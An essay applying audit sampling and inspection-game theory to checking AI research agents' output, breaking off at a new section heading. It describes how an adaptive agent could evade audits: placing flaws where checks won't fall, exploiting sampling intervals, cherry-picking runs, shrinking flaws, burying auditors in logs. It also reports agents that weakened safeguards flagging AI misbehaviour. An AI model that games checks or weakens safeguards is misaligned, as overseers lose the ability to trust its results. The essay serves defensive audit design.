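# Random audits against agents that adapt: what tax enforcement and inspection games imply for checking AI research

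## Why audits are sampled, and what they are for

An audit is an examination of work or records by someone who did not produce them, to find out whether they meet a standard. Accountants audit company books, tax authorities audit returns, and safety inspectors audit factories and mines. In most of these settings the auditor checks only a small part of the material, because checking all of it would cost too much. The auditor therefore has to decide how many items to check, which ones, and how much to reveal about the choice.

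Financial auditing has the most settled terms for sampling. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, defines audit sampling in its standard ISA (UK) 530 as applying audit procedures to less than 100% of the items in a population, with every item having some chance of selection. The population is the whole set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every invoice a firm paid last year.

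Auditors ordinarily sample as if nobody had placed errors to avoid the checks. This fails when the audited party can learn or guess where the checks will fall, and adjusts. Economists who study tax enforcement have worked on this problem for decades, and so have game theorists, who call it the inspection game. In this game, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may gain by breaking a rule. AI laboratories now have a version of this problem because AI systems do a growing share of their research and staff have time to check only some of it.

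### Research agents and the people who check them

A research agent is an AI system that designs, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "agent" to mean a language model that works in a loop rather than answering a single prompt. The model reads files and tool output, chooses an action such as running code, reads the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

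*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This would include a system that only proposes hypotheses as well as one that takes an idea to a finished manuscript. Auditing matters most for agents near the manuscript end of that range, which produce a result and make a claim about it.

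These agents already do a good deal of work. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its own researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the headline estimate is that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the doubling isn't a clean measure of ability. For an auditor the level matters more than the trend, because agents still fail or need help on more than half of these tasks, and someone has to find out which ones.

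The researchers who could check the agents' work have little time to do it. Agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of agent activity for each researcher each day. If checking an hour of it properly took only ten minutes, the researcher would spend more than seven and a half hours a day checking and get nothing else done. This overstates the load somewhat, since a lot of the activity yields nothing worth checking, but ten minutes is optimistic for an experiment that the checker may have to run again. Researchers also spend time steering the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

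Scientists elsewhere describe something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 of them, who said AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week. But they also reported spending substantial time verifying its output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

In formal theorem proving, as Ding and colleagues point out, a program called a proof assistant verifies every logical step, so a laboratory can check all of the output instead of sampling it. Most experimental work has no such checker, so someone must read the code, repeat the training run and judge whether the comparison was fair. Often the records that would speed this up are missing. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices)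 or the logs of what the system did. Those figures cover public releases, but a laboratory that audits its own agents can require full logs, and probably should before it hires more auditors.

Laboratories usually combine automatic and human checks. A test suite or a second model grades everything, while people audit outcomes and decide what goes into use. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop" and put nearly all the work they survey in this category. Human checks are needed because automatic graders make mistakes, but are also the ones in short supply.

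### A thousand results and fifty checks

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory's research agent delivers 1,000 results a month. Each result is one experiment, with its code, its logs and a short written claim about what the experiment showed. The laboratory's auditors can check 50 of them. If a full check takes one person a working day, and a month has 20 working days, checking 50 results takes two and a half people, while checking all 1,000 would take 50 people.

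The population is the month's 1,000 results. A flaw is anything in a result, deliberate or accidental, that a correct and complete check would reject. A bug that lets test data leak into training is a flaw, and so is a figure in the write-up that doesn't match the logs.

The audit rate is the probability that the auditors check a given item. If they draw 50 results at random from the 1,000, the audit rate is 5% for every result. The rate can also vary between results. The auditors might check all 20 results that feed into the next big training run and spread the remaining 30 checks randomly over the other 980. The audit rate would then be 100% for those 20 results and about 3% for the others.

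Check sensitivity is the probability that a check of a flawed item finds the flaw. An auditor who reads the write-up but never opens the code will have low sensitivity for bugs. With an audit rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, any particular flaw has a 4% chance of being found. The Irish audit supervisor's standard, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), uses a related term, non-sampling risk, for the risk that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for reasons unrelated to sampling. Missing a flaw in an item that was checked is one example, and drawing a larger sample does not raise the auditor's sensitivity.

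### Estimating, catching and deterring

Auditors may want to estimate how much is wrong, to catch particular flaws before they do harm, or to deter flaws from arising. A sample that is good for one of these purposes can be close to useless for another.

Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 results contain a flaw and, for simplicity, that a check never misses one. If the auditors draw 50 results at random, they will find five flawed results on average, and between two and eight in roughly nine months out of ten. Their estimate of the flaw rate will then be between 4% and 16%, when the true rate is 10%. That is precise enough for many decisions, because it tells the laboratory that the agent's work is neither nearly free of flaws nor mostly worthless. If the true rate holds steady for a year, the auditors will have made 600 checks, and their estimate will usually be within two or three percentage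 points of it.

The same sample is poor at catching flaws. The auditors find five and miss the other 95. The problem is worse if flaws are rare and serious. Suppose the month's work contains only one flaw, in the test that decides whether a new model is safe to release. A random draw of 50 misses it 95% of the time. Having found nothing, the auditors correctly conclude that very little of the agent's work is flawed, but the laboratory still releases the model based on a broken test.

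To catch more flaws, the auditors have to choose differently. If they can rank results by how suspicious they look, and the 50 most suspicious contain 30 of the 100 flaws, checking those 50 catches 30 flaws where the random draw caught five. But they lose the estimate of how many results are flawed overall. Anybody who scales up 30 flaws in 50 checks will conclude that 60% of the agent's results are flawed, which is six times too high. Sampling under the British accounting standard is meant for estimation. Its stated objective, in the FRC text, is to provide a reasonable basis for conclusions about the population. A laboratory that borrows its sampling methods from accountants also borrows that objective, perhaps without noticing.

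Deterrence differs from estimating and catching flaws because its benefit lies mostly in items that the auditors never open. An audit that deterred perfectly would find no flaws, so the number of flaws found is a bad measure of deterrence. Deterrence also depends on what the audited party knows, since an audit can't change the behavior of people who don't know about it, whereas auditors can estimate and catch flaws in secret.

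Deterrence also depends on what happens after a flaw is found. Suppose that skipping a step saves a contractor an hour of work, and that the only consequence of discovery is having to do that work. At an audit rate of 5%, the contractor who skips the step can expect to lose three minutes on average, so the 50 checks that gave a decent estimate of the flaw rate provide almost no reason to do the step. If discovery instead means forty hours of unpaid work, the expected loss is two hours, and the same 50 checks might deter a great deal of skipping. It is clear what a penalty is for a contractor or a taxpayer but much less clear for an AI system, and a lot of what the tax literature has to offer depends on the answer.

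### Error, carelessness and evasion

The definition of a flaw does not specify its cause, so a flaw may be an honest error. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A sign error like this is among the most innocent kinds of flaw, though it also shows that one flaw can undermine several results.

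In careless corner-cutting, the worker skips something that takes effort but isn't aiming for a false result. The worker might do one training run where the plan called for five, or beat a rival method without having tuned it. In deliberate evasion, the worker knowingly produces the flaw and hides it, for example by running an experiment twenty times, reporting the best run and deleting the logs of the others. Tax returns contain honest mistakes as well as corner-cutting and evasion. One person copies a figure wrongly, another guesses at expenses instead of sorting through the receipts, and a third leaves out cash income because no bank or employer has a record of it.

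Honest error, carelessness and evasion respond differently to checking. Honest error hardly changes with the audit rate, since people can take more care but cannot decide to stop making mistakes they haven't noticed. Carelessness tends to decrease where checks are likely, because extra effort is more worthwhile there. Evasion may also decrease, or it may move to areas that auditors seldom check.

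An auditor with one flawed result often can't tell what caused the flaw. Ding and colleagues list some ways an AI-written manuscript can fail: a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. Most of these could come from carelessness or something worse, and a couple could be honest mistakes.

The auditor can often do without the diagnosis, because the design of an audit depends on whether the audited party is a strategic agent, meaning one that changes what it does, or where or when it does it, in response to the checks it expects. ("Agent" is the economists' term and covers people and firms as well as software.) This definition makes no claim about motives. A cook who scrubs the kitchen on Mondays because the inspector comes on Mondays is strategic, even if the habit formed without any thought. Similarly, an AI system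 rewarded in training for passing checks may end up thorough on the kinds of result its graders examined and sloppy on the rest. The auditor faces the same pattern of flaws whether or not the system is trying to deceive anyone. This is a practical concern. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

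A laboratory can test whether an agent is strategic in this sense. It could label a random half of the agent's assignments as certain to be audited and the other half as exempt, then check 25 results from each half regardless of the label. Similar flaw rates in the two halves would suggest that the agent doesn't respond to the labels, although it might still respond to some other cue. A clearly higher rate among the supposedly exempt results would mean the agent is strategic. With only 25 checks on each side, however, even a tripling of the flaw rate, from 10% to 30%, could be mistaken for chance in a single month, so the laboratory would have to devote its whole audit budget to this test for several months to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

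## What a financial audit sample assumes about errors

Financial auditors can draw a sample without knowing whether the client is strategic. They look for misstatements, which are wrong or missing figures in the accounts, and the same sample can reveal a typing error or a fraud. But their conclusions depend on how many misstatements there are, how large they are and whether the records show them, and a client with something to hide can influence all three.

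### From fifty invoices to a verdict on the accounts

An auditor tries to find out whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, not to certify that every figure is right. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, such as investors and lenders. What counts as material therefore depends on the company. An error of $50,000 might matter to a small family firm's bank but not to an oil company's shareholders.

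For each account they test, auditors set a limit called tolerable misstatement. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, this is the most the account could be wrong by without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. Auditors leave a margin because, as the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA) explains, errors too small to matter individually can add up, and some will go undetected.

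Auditors then select the sample, which should be representative of the population. Under the definition in the AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the professional body for American accountants, auditors can expect a sample to be representative if it is free from selection bias, though its errors need not exactly match those in the population.

Finally, auditors project the errors they found onto the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor checks 50 items out of 1,000, as in the laboratory's monthly audit. The auditor takes every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatement. Since the sample is a twentieth of the population, the projected overstatement is $60,000. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, the projection exceeds it, and the auditor has to do more work or ask the company to investigate. A projection of $10,000 would be reassuring, because the actual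 overstatement could be much larger than projected and still be below $50,000.

When auditors project errors from a sample, they assume each one represents about nineteen more that they didn't see. IAASA lets them dismiss an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after they have done extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the population.

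If the draw is random, the projection is right on average wherever the errors are. In a single audit, though, it is useful only if the errors are fairly numerous. Suppose a company has overstated its invoices by $60,000 in total. If 100 invoices are each $600 too high, the projection from 50 checks will usually be between $24,000 and $96,000. If all $60,000 is in one invoice, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing it and projecting zero, and a 5% chance of finding it and projecting $1.2 million. The average is still $60,000, but neither projection is close to that.

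Auditors reduce the risk of missing a large error by checking every large item and sampling only the rest. The PCAOB suggests doing this for items that could individually contain a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount. This works when the items that could contain large errors look large in the records, but a dishonest client may be able to make them look small.

### The chance of finding at least one flaw

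A laboratory might have no natural equivalent of a dollar total, and may only want to know how likely an audit is to find at least one flaw. Suppose an agent delivers N results, k of them contain a flaw, and the auditors check n results at random. Assume for now that checking a flawed result always reveals the flaw.

Let C(N, n) stand for the number of different samples of n items that the auditors could draw from N. To miss every flaw, they must draw all n items from the N − k sound ones, and there are C(N − k, n) ways to do that. Every sample is equally likely, so the chance of missing everything is the second number divided by the first, and

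P(at least one flaw found) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

With N = 1,000, n = 50 and k = 10, the chance of missing every flaw is easier to calculate one flawed item at a time. The first is left out of the sample with probability 950/1,000. If it is, the 50 checks all fall among the other 999 items, so the second is left out with probability 949/999, and so on down to 941/991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.60, so the auditors have about a 40% chance of finding at least one flaw.

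| Flawed results among 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 5 | 23% | 450 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |

Fifty checks are nearly enough to be confident of finding at least one flaw if 5% of the results are flawed. If only ten results were flawed, the laboratory would need about 260 checks, five times its budget. If only one were flawed, it would have to check almost every result.

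Auditors also sample to check whether staff follow a company's internal controls, for example whether someone approved each payment. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. By the same arithmetic, if the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Finding no failures is therefore decent evidence against a failure rate above 5%, but very weak evidence against ten flaws in 1,000, because a sample of 60 would miss all ten more than half the time.

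Accountants also learn that the size of a large population has little effect on the sample they need, which is true if errors occur at a steady rate. If 1% of an agent's results are flawed, 50 random checks have about a 40% chance of finding a flaw, whether the agent delivers 1,000 results or 10,000. But if the number of flaws stays at ten as the output grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance drops to about 5%. The rule suits accidental errors, which tend to increase with the amount of work. An agent that needs only a few false results to make its favored method look good has no reason to produce more of them when its output rises, and the extra sound results would make the false ones harder to find.

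### Where the flaws are

The formula includes the number of flaws but not their positions. The same number of possible samples miss all ten flaws, whichever ten results the agent corrupts. The agent therefore gains nothing by moving the flaws to the last day of the month or hiding them in dull experiments, even if it knows the formula and the audit rate.

This depends on a private draw, a random selection whose outcome the audited party cannot learn before its work is fixed. The probabilities can be public. The simplest way to get a private draw is to generate the random numbers after the agent has handed in its results and logs and can no longer edit them. An agent that saw the selection in advance could put its ten flaws among the 950 results that nobody would open, and the chance of finding one would fall from 40% to zero.

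The draw must also make every set of 50 results equally likely, which is stricter than giving every result the same 5% chance. The PCAOB's auditor took every twentieth item, which gives each item a 5% chance if the starting point is random between 1 and 20. But if an agent knows the interval and spaces its ten flaws exactly twenty results apart, the audit finds either all ten or none, depending on the starting point, and the chance of finding any is 5% instead of 40%. IAASA tells auditors who use this method to make sure that the interval doesn't coincide with a pattern in the population, but an agent that adapts could create such a pattern on purpose. A laboratory can keep the pattern from helping the agent, without extra work, by drawing 50 separate random numbers.

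Even when the sample is properly drawn and kept secret, a strategic agent can lower its chance of being caught by producing fewer flaws. Going from fifty flaws to ten cuts the chance of discovery from 93% to 40%. The auditors have then partly succeeded, since there are forty fewer flaws, but the remaining ten may be the most valuable to the agent and the most harmful to the laboratory.

An agent that adapts can also make each flaw small. A human researcher who rounds every improvement slightly upward may never produce a result that an auditor would reject, though a hundred such results together could make a weak method look strong. Financial auditors address this through projection, because they add up the amounts by which items are wrong. A laboratory that records only "pass" or "fail" loses that information. It would do better to record the size and direction of each discrepancy.

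The agent can also choose the kind of flaw. The symmetry argument guarantees only that auditors open a flawed item with a certain probability, and they may open it and see nothing wrong. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, says that people who commit fraud typically conceal it, for instance by altering shipping documents or forging signatures, and that audits rarely involve authenticating such documents. For goods in a warehouse, it suggests that auditors look inside the boxes and check whether they are stacked in hollow squares, which make a pile look fuller than it is. More checks of the outside of the pile would not reveal the empty space inside.

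Finally, when auditors don't select items uniformly, the agent can choose which ones to corrupt. If they pick by judgment, it can learn their habits. IAASA permits selection without a formal method but warns auditors against avoiding items that are hard to locate, and against always choosing or always avoiding the first or last entries on a page. Clients may exploit such habits. In an experiment reported by the University of Florida (2025), client managers were more likely to be uncooperative when they were deliberately misreporting, and they correctly expected this to discourage auditors from looking closely. A research agent could have the same effect by producing confusing code and enormous logs, since a tired auditor with a free choice may well pick something else.

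### Sampling by the dollar

Auditors often give larger items a higher chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars and then examines the invoices that contain them. Suppose a company's invoices total $1 million and the auditor wants 50 draws. The auditor picks a random dollar among the first $20,000 and then every 20,000th dollar after it. An invoice for $20,000 or more is always selected. An invoice for $2,000 has a 10% chance of being selected, and one for $200 has a 1% chance. IAASA notes that this method directs effort to the larger items and can allow a smaller sample.

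The method works well against overstatement. If the company inflates a $1,000 sales invoice to $40,000, the chance that the auditor will examine it rises from 5% to 100%.

Suppose the auditor applies the same method to the company's debts, which the company wants to understate. The ledger lists debts of $1 million, and the auditor selects one dollar in every $20,000. The company owes one supplier $40,000 but has recorded only $1,000. The auditor would have been certain to select a correct entry, but has only a 5% chance of selecting this one. The company owes another supplier $40,000 and has left that debt out of the ledger, so the auditor cannot select it. The company has hidden $79,000, and 95% of the time the auditor examines neither debt. Doubling the number of draws to 100 would raise the chance of selecting the understated debt to 10%, but the chance of selecting the missing one would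 still be zero.

The PCAOB's remedy is to sample from a different list that would include the omitted items. To find missing debts, auditors can sample the company's payments after year-end and check which ones settled debts that should have been in the accounts. To find missing sales, they can sample shipping documents.

A similar problem arises in AI laboratories when an agent reports only the best of twenty runs, because no sample of submitted results contains the other nineteen. But the laboratory's computing cluster usually keeps a record of every job. Auditors can find the missing runs by sampling from that record and checking what became of each job, provided the agent cannot edit the record. As with the understated debt, an agent that reports a serious side effect as trivial also makes a check less likely if auditors favor results with large reported effects.

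### Rules against being predictable

Financial auditors deal with adaptation mainly through their rules on fraud, which apply alongside the rules on sampling. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors responding to fraud risks to include "an element of unpredictability" in what they do, when they do it and how much of it they do. The IAASB is the international board whose standards the British and Irish regulators adapt. It presented the revision in July 2025 as a response to global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud, and the new text applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. According to Ciferi's *Side-by-side comparison*, the previous version already contained the unpredictability requirement, with less guidance on what would qualify.

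The IAASB's reason for making some audit work unpredictable is that people inside a company who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal fraud. Its examples include arriving at a site unannounced, testing at a different time than expected, changing the sampling method, and testing accounts that would normally be too small to matter.

American auditors have a similar obligation under the PCAOB's *AS 2301* (2010), which covers responses to the risk of misstatement. They should vary their procedures from year to year, for example by testing items with lower amounts or items otherwise outside the usual selection criteria. This would give the $40,000 debt recorded as $1,000 a better chance of being checked. The PCAOB's fraud standard adds surprise procedures, such as counting cash without warning or observing inventory on an unexpected date.

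The IAASB sets no probabilities and lets auditors use their professional judgment to decide how much unpredictability is enough. An audit firm that visits one unexpected warehouse a year adds some unpredictability, but a manager with thirty warehouses may not worry much about it.

The rules also show where auditors will look. The PCAOB says that fraudulent bookkeeping entries are often made at the end of a reporting period, and tells auditors to focus their testing there. It lists other warning signs, such as round numbers, seldom-used accounts and entries by people who don't normally make them. A finance director who reads this list can avoid these signs by having the usual clerk make a fraudulent entry before the end of the period, for an amount that isn't round. The PCAOB seems aware of this problem, since it also asks auditors to consider testing entries from the rest of the year. The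 published signs are still useful for finding accidental errors and unsophisticated frauds.

### Whether auditors think about what the client expects

Telling auditors to be unpredictable won't achieve much if they don't consider what the client predicts. The sampling standards treat the amount of misstatement the auditor expects as an input. IAASA lists it among the factors that increase the sample size, and auditors estimate it partly from the results of earlier audits. Patterson's 1993 model of strategic sample size instead treats the audit as a game in which the client's choice of misstatement and the auditor's choice of sample depend on each other. *An experimental investigation of auditor-auditee interaction under ambiguity* (Zimbelman and Waller, 1999) studied this kind of interaction in the laboratory.

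*Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) reports a later experiment that bears on where auditors should look. Some participants played auditors, who divided limited resources among several accounts, and others played managers, who could deliberately misstate those accounts. The accounts differed in their risk of misstatement from ordinary causes. Auditors concentrated on the high-risk accounts, following the usual recommendation, and managers responded by misstating the low-risk accounts more often.

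Bowlin then asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. According to the dissertation on this experiment, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, these auditors used more resources and devoted almost all of the increase to the low-risk accounts. The prompt had this effect whether the auditors had more or fewer resources available, so a tight budget alone does not explain the neglect of low-risk accounts. The auditors hadn't been thinking about the managers' expectations and responses until the prompt led them to.

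Practicing auditors show a similar weakness when they plan audits. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, asked audit managers to plan an audit for a case with a high risk of fraud. They compared each plan with the changes to standard procedures that a panel of fraud experts had identified as effective for that case. Some managers first considered how the client might be hiding a fraud from them, some brainstormed in groups, some did both, and some did neither. Either exercise led to more effective changes than doing neither, but doing both was not significantly better than doing one.

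A laboratory could adopt the less demanding exercise now. Before choosing which results to check, each auditor would write down which ones the agent would expect them to skip, then move a few checks to those results. The evidence for this exercise comes from people auditing other people's accounts, and an auditor may be much worse at guessing what an AI system expects than what a finance director expects. A private random draw doesn't require that guess, which is a good reason to reserve part of the budget for one.

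Auditors may also deter fraud by letting clients know that they consider how managers might manipulate the accounts or react to the audit itself. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research in which managers who learned this saw a higher risk of getting caught and were less likely to commit fraud, even without being told which items the auditors would check.

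## The inspection game and the value of committing to an audit rate

The inspection game is a mathematical model of an auditor and a client who each consider what the other expects. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes it from quality control, where there is no adversary.

Much of the theory of inspection games comes from arms control. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts at it to the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections. Avenhaus defends the theorists' assumption, which officials have often complained about, that a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. The defense is that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. A laboratory can model its research agent as a possible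 cheat for the same reason, without believing that the agent has done anything wrong.

### Why neither side can be predictable

Suppose a research agent can either do a piece of work properly or break a rule, for instance by reporting the best of twenty runs as if it were the only one. The agent's payoff is 0 if it complies, g if it breaks the rule and the inspector doesn't check, and −f if it breaks the rule and the inspector checks. For an AI system, these payoffs might be rewards in training. A check lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and catching a violation is worth b more to the inspector than missing it. Assume for now that checks reveal every violation and never accuse an agent that complied. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

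With g = 1, f = 9, c = 1 and b = 20, the payoffs are as follows. The inspector's payoffs leave out the harm that violations cause, an omission that matters later.

| | Agent complies | Agent breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −1, agent 0 | Inspector +19, agent −9 |
| Inspector doesn't check | Inspector 0, agent 0 | Inspector 0, agent +1 |

None of the four pairs of fixed choices is stable, because one side can always gain by switching. If the inspector always checks, the agent does best to comply. But then the checks use resources and find nothing, so the inspector does better to stop. Once the inspector stops, the agent gains by breaking the rule, and the inspector then gains by checking again.

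The game is stable only if both sides use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Let p be the audit rate and q the probability that the agent breaks the rule. An agent that breaks the rule gains g with probability 1 − p and loses f with probability p, so on average it gets (1 − p)g − pf. It is indifferent between breaking the rule and complying when this equals 0, which gives

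p = g / (g + f).

A check costs the inspector c and brings in b with probability q. The inspector is therefore indifferent between checking and not checking when qb = c, or

q = c / b.

With the numbers above, the inspector checks 10% of items and the agent breaks the rule 5% of the time. At an audit rate of 10%, a violation gives the agent 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as complying. At a violation rate of 5%, a check gains the inspector 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which equals its cost. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

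Players who are indifferent between their options don't have to randomize deliberately. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, points out that the equilibrium requires only that each side's choices seem random to the other. A football captain could choose plays by whether the time remaining is an odd or an even number, provided the other team hasn't worked this out. Similarly, a violation rate of 5% could mean that one agent in twenty always breaks the rule and the rest never do. But if an agent studies the auditor's checks, real random numbers are the auditor's safest way to seem random.

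### The deterrence threshold

The rate g/(g + f) is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit rate at which an agent no longer expects to gain by breaking the rule. It depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the gain.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Deterrence threshold | Checks needed per 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 9 | 10% | 100 |
| 19 | 5% | 50 |
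| 99 | 1% | 10 |

The top row applies to the contractor whose only penalty for skipping an hour's work is having to do it. If the penalty is forty hours of unpaid work, a contractor caught skipping one hour ends up 39 hours worse off, and the threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. A laboratory that spreads 50 checks evenly over 1,000 results can deter violations only if the agent would lose at least 19 times as much by getting caught as it would gain from an undetected violation.

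Avenhaus applies the formula to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, and one caught without a ticket pays the fine instead, so the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket cost €3 and the fine were €60, inspectors would have to check 5% of passengers. Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula.

In equilibrium, the fines would also have covered the cost of the inspectors exactly. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before being checked. The complaint may also have been misplaced, since inspectors who persuaded every passenger to buy a ticket would collect no fines.

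### The penalty paradox

Suppose the laboratory raises the penalty f from 9 to 19. In equilibrium, the audit rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the violation rate stays at 5% because c/b hasn't changed. The higher penalty would deter the agent if the inspector kept checking at 10%. But then the checks would find nothing, and the inspector would cut back until violations were worthwhile again.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) examines crime as a game between criminals and the police. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker had modeled criminals as facing a fixed chance of detection, so in his model a higher penalty always makes crime less attractive. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as if it were a force of nature.

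Rasmusen gives a football example with the same logic. The captain of the attacking team comes to dislike passing because his receivers get the crowd's attention. In equilibrium he passes as often as before, and the defense guards against passes less. But if the defense isn't sure how the captain feels, a captain who dislikes passing may stop passing altogether. The penalty paradox therefore depends on the inspector knowing that the penalty has changed and adjusting to it.

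The violation rate depends on the inspector's costs. If better logs halved the cost of a check, violations would fall from 5% to 2.5%, while the audit rate would stay at 10%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", in which a change in one side's incentives affects only the other side's behavior.

*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) contains two sets of objections and a reply. Bianco thought the game should be repeated instead of played once. Ordeshook thought two players were too few and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, later objected that the argument assumes the police are unsupervised, which they are not.

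The paradox depends on the inspector cutting back on checks. An inspector who will meet the same agent every month may keep checking to protect a reputation, and a supervisor can forbid the cut. The paradox is therefore most convincing when the inspector has no supervisor and decides each time whether a check is worth the trouble.

Experiments support about half of the prediction. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people in Leipzig play a version of the game. The players first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half could spend 5 points to inspect someone, and received 10 if they uncovered a theft. Each person played 15 rounds with a punishment of 6 points and 15 with a punishment of 25.

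In equilibrium, the harsher punishment would have cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and left the theft rate at 50%. Instead, inspectors reduced their inspections by less than the theory predicts, and thieves, who should not have responded at all, stole significantly less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't reason as far as the theory assumes. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern and finds that people learn only slowly in this game. This is a guess, but an AI system that has faced similar checks many thousands of times in training might come closer to the equilibrium than a person who plays thirty rounds.

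Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found that enforcers moved in the opposite direction. Their 675 participants played in groups of three. One person could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the probability of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Enforcers chose a higher probability of detection when someone had deliberately chosen a higher sanction, but not when a computer had drawn the sanction at random.

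This test of the paradox is imperfect because each group played only once, with the sanction set first, and only four of the 151 groups that could choose a sanction chose the highest. The results for the potential takers may be more useful. They saw the sanction but not the detection probability, and on average they expected roughly the same chance of detection at every level of sanction. People apparently don't infer the chance of detection from the size of the penalty, so an auditor who wants them to know it has to tell them.

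### Announcing the rate

In the equilibrium of the two-player game, the laboratory audits some results and still suffers violations. Suppose a missed violation does 20 units of harm and a caught one does none. For every 1,000 results, the auditors make 100 checks and the agent breaks the rule 50 times, so the auditors catch five violations on average. The checks add 100 units to the laboratory's loss and the 45 missed violations add 900, for a total of 1,000.

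The game theorist Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by committing to an audit rate, which means announcing it in advance and being unable to change it. Suppose the laboratory commits to checking 11% of results. A violation now gives the agent 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.1 on average, so the agent complies every time. The laboratory runs 110 checks and suffers no violations, so its total cost falls from 1,000 to 110.

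The result depends heavily on which side of the threshold the announced rate falls.

| Announced audit rate | Violations per 1,000 results | Cost of checks | Harm from missed violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 19,000 | 19,050 |
| 9% | 1,000 | 90 | 18,200 | 18,290 |
| 11% | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 20% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Announcing a rate of 9% is much worse than announcing nothing, because the agent then knows it can expect to gain from violations. Checking too much does little harm by comparison, so a laboratory that is unsure of the agent's gains and losses should leave a margin above its estimate of the threshold. If f might be as low as 6, the threshold might be as high as 14.3%, and a rate of 15% would require only 40 more checks than a rate of 11%. Real agents may differ in what they stand to gain, and violations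 would then fall more gradually as the rate rises, but there would still be good reason to leave a margin.

Commitment also removes the penalty paradox. If f rises from 9 to 19, a committed laboratory can cut its audit rate from 11% to 6% and still have no violations, or it can stay at 11% and be well protected if it has misjudged the agent.

### When the agent can count the checks

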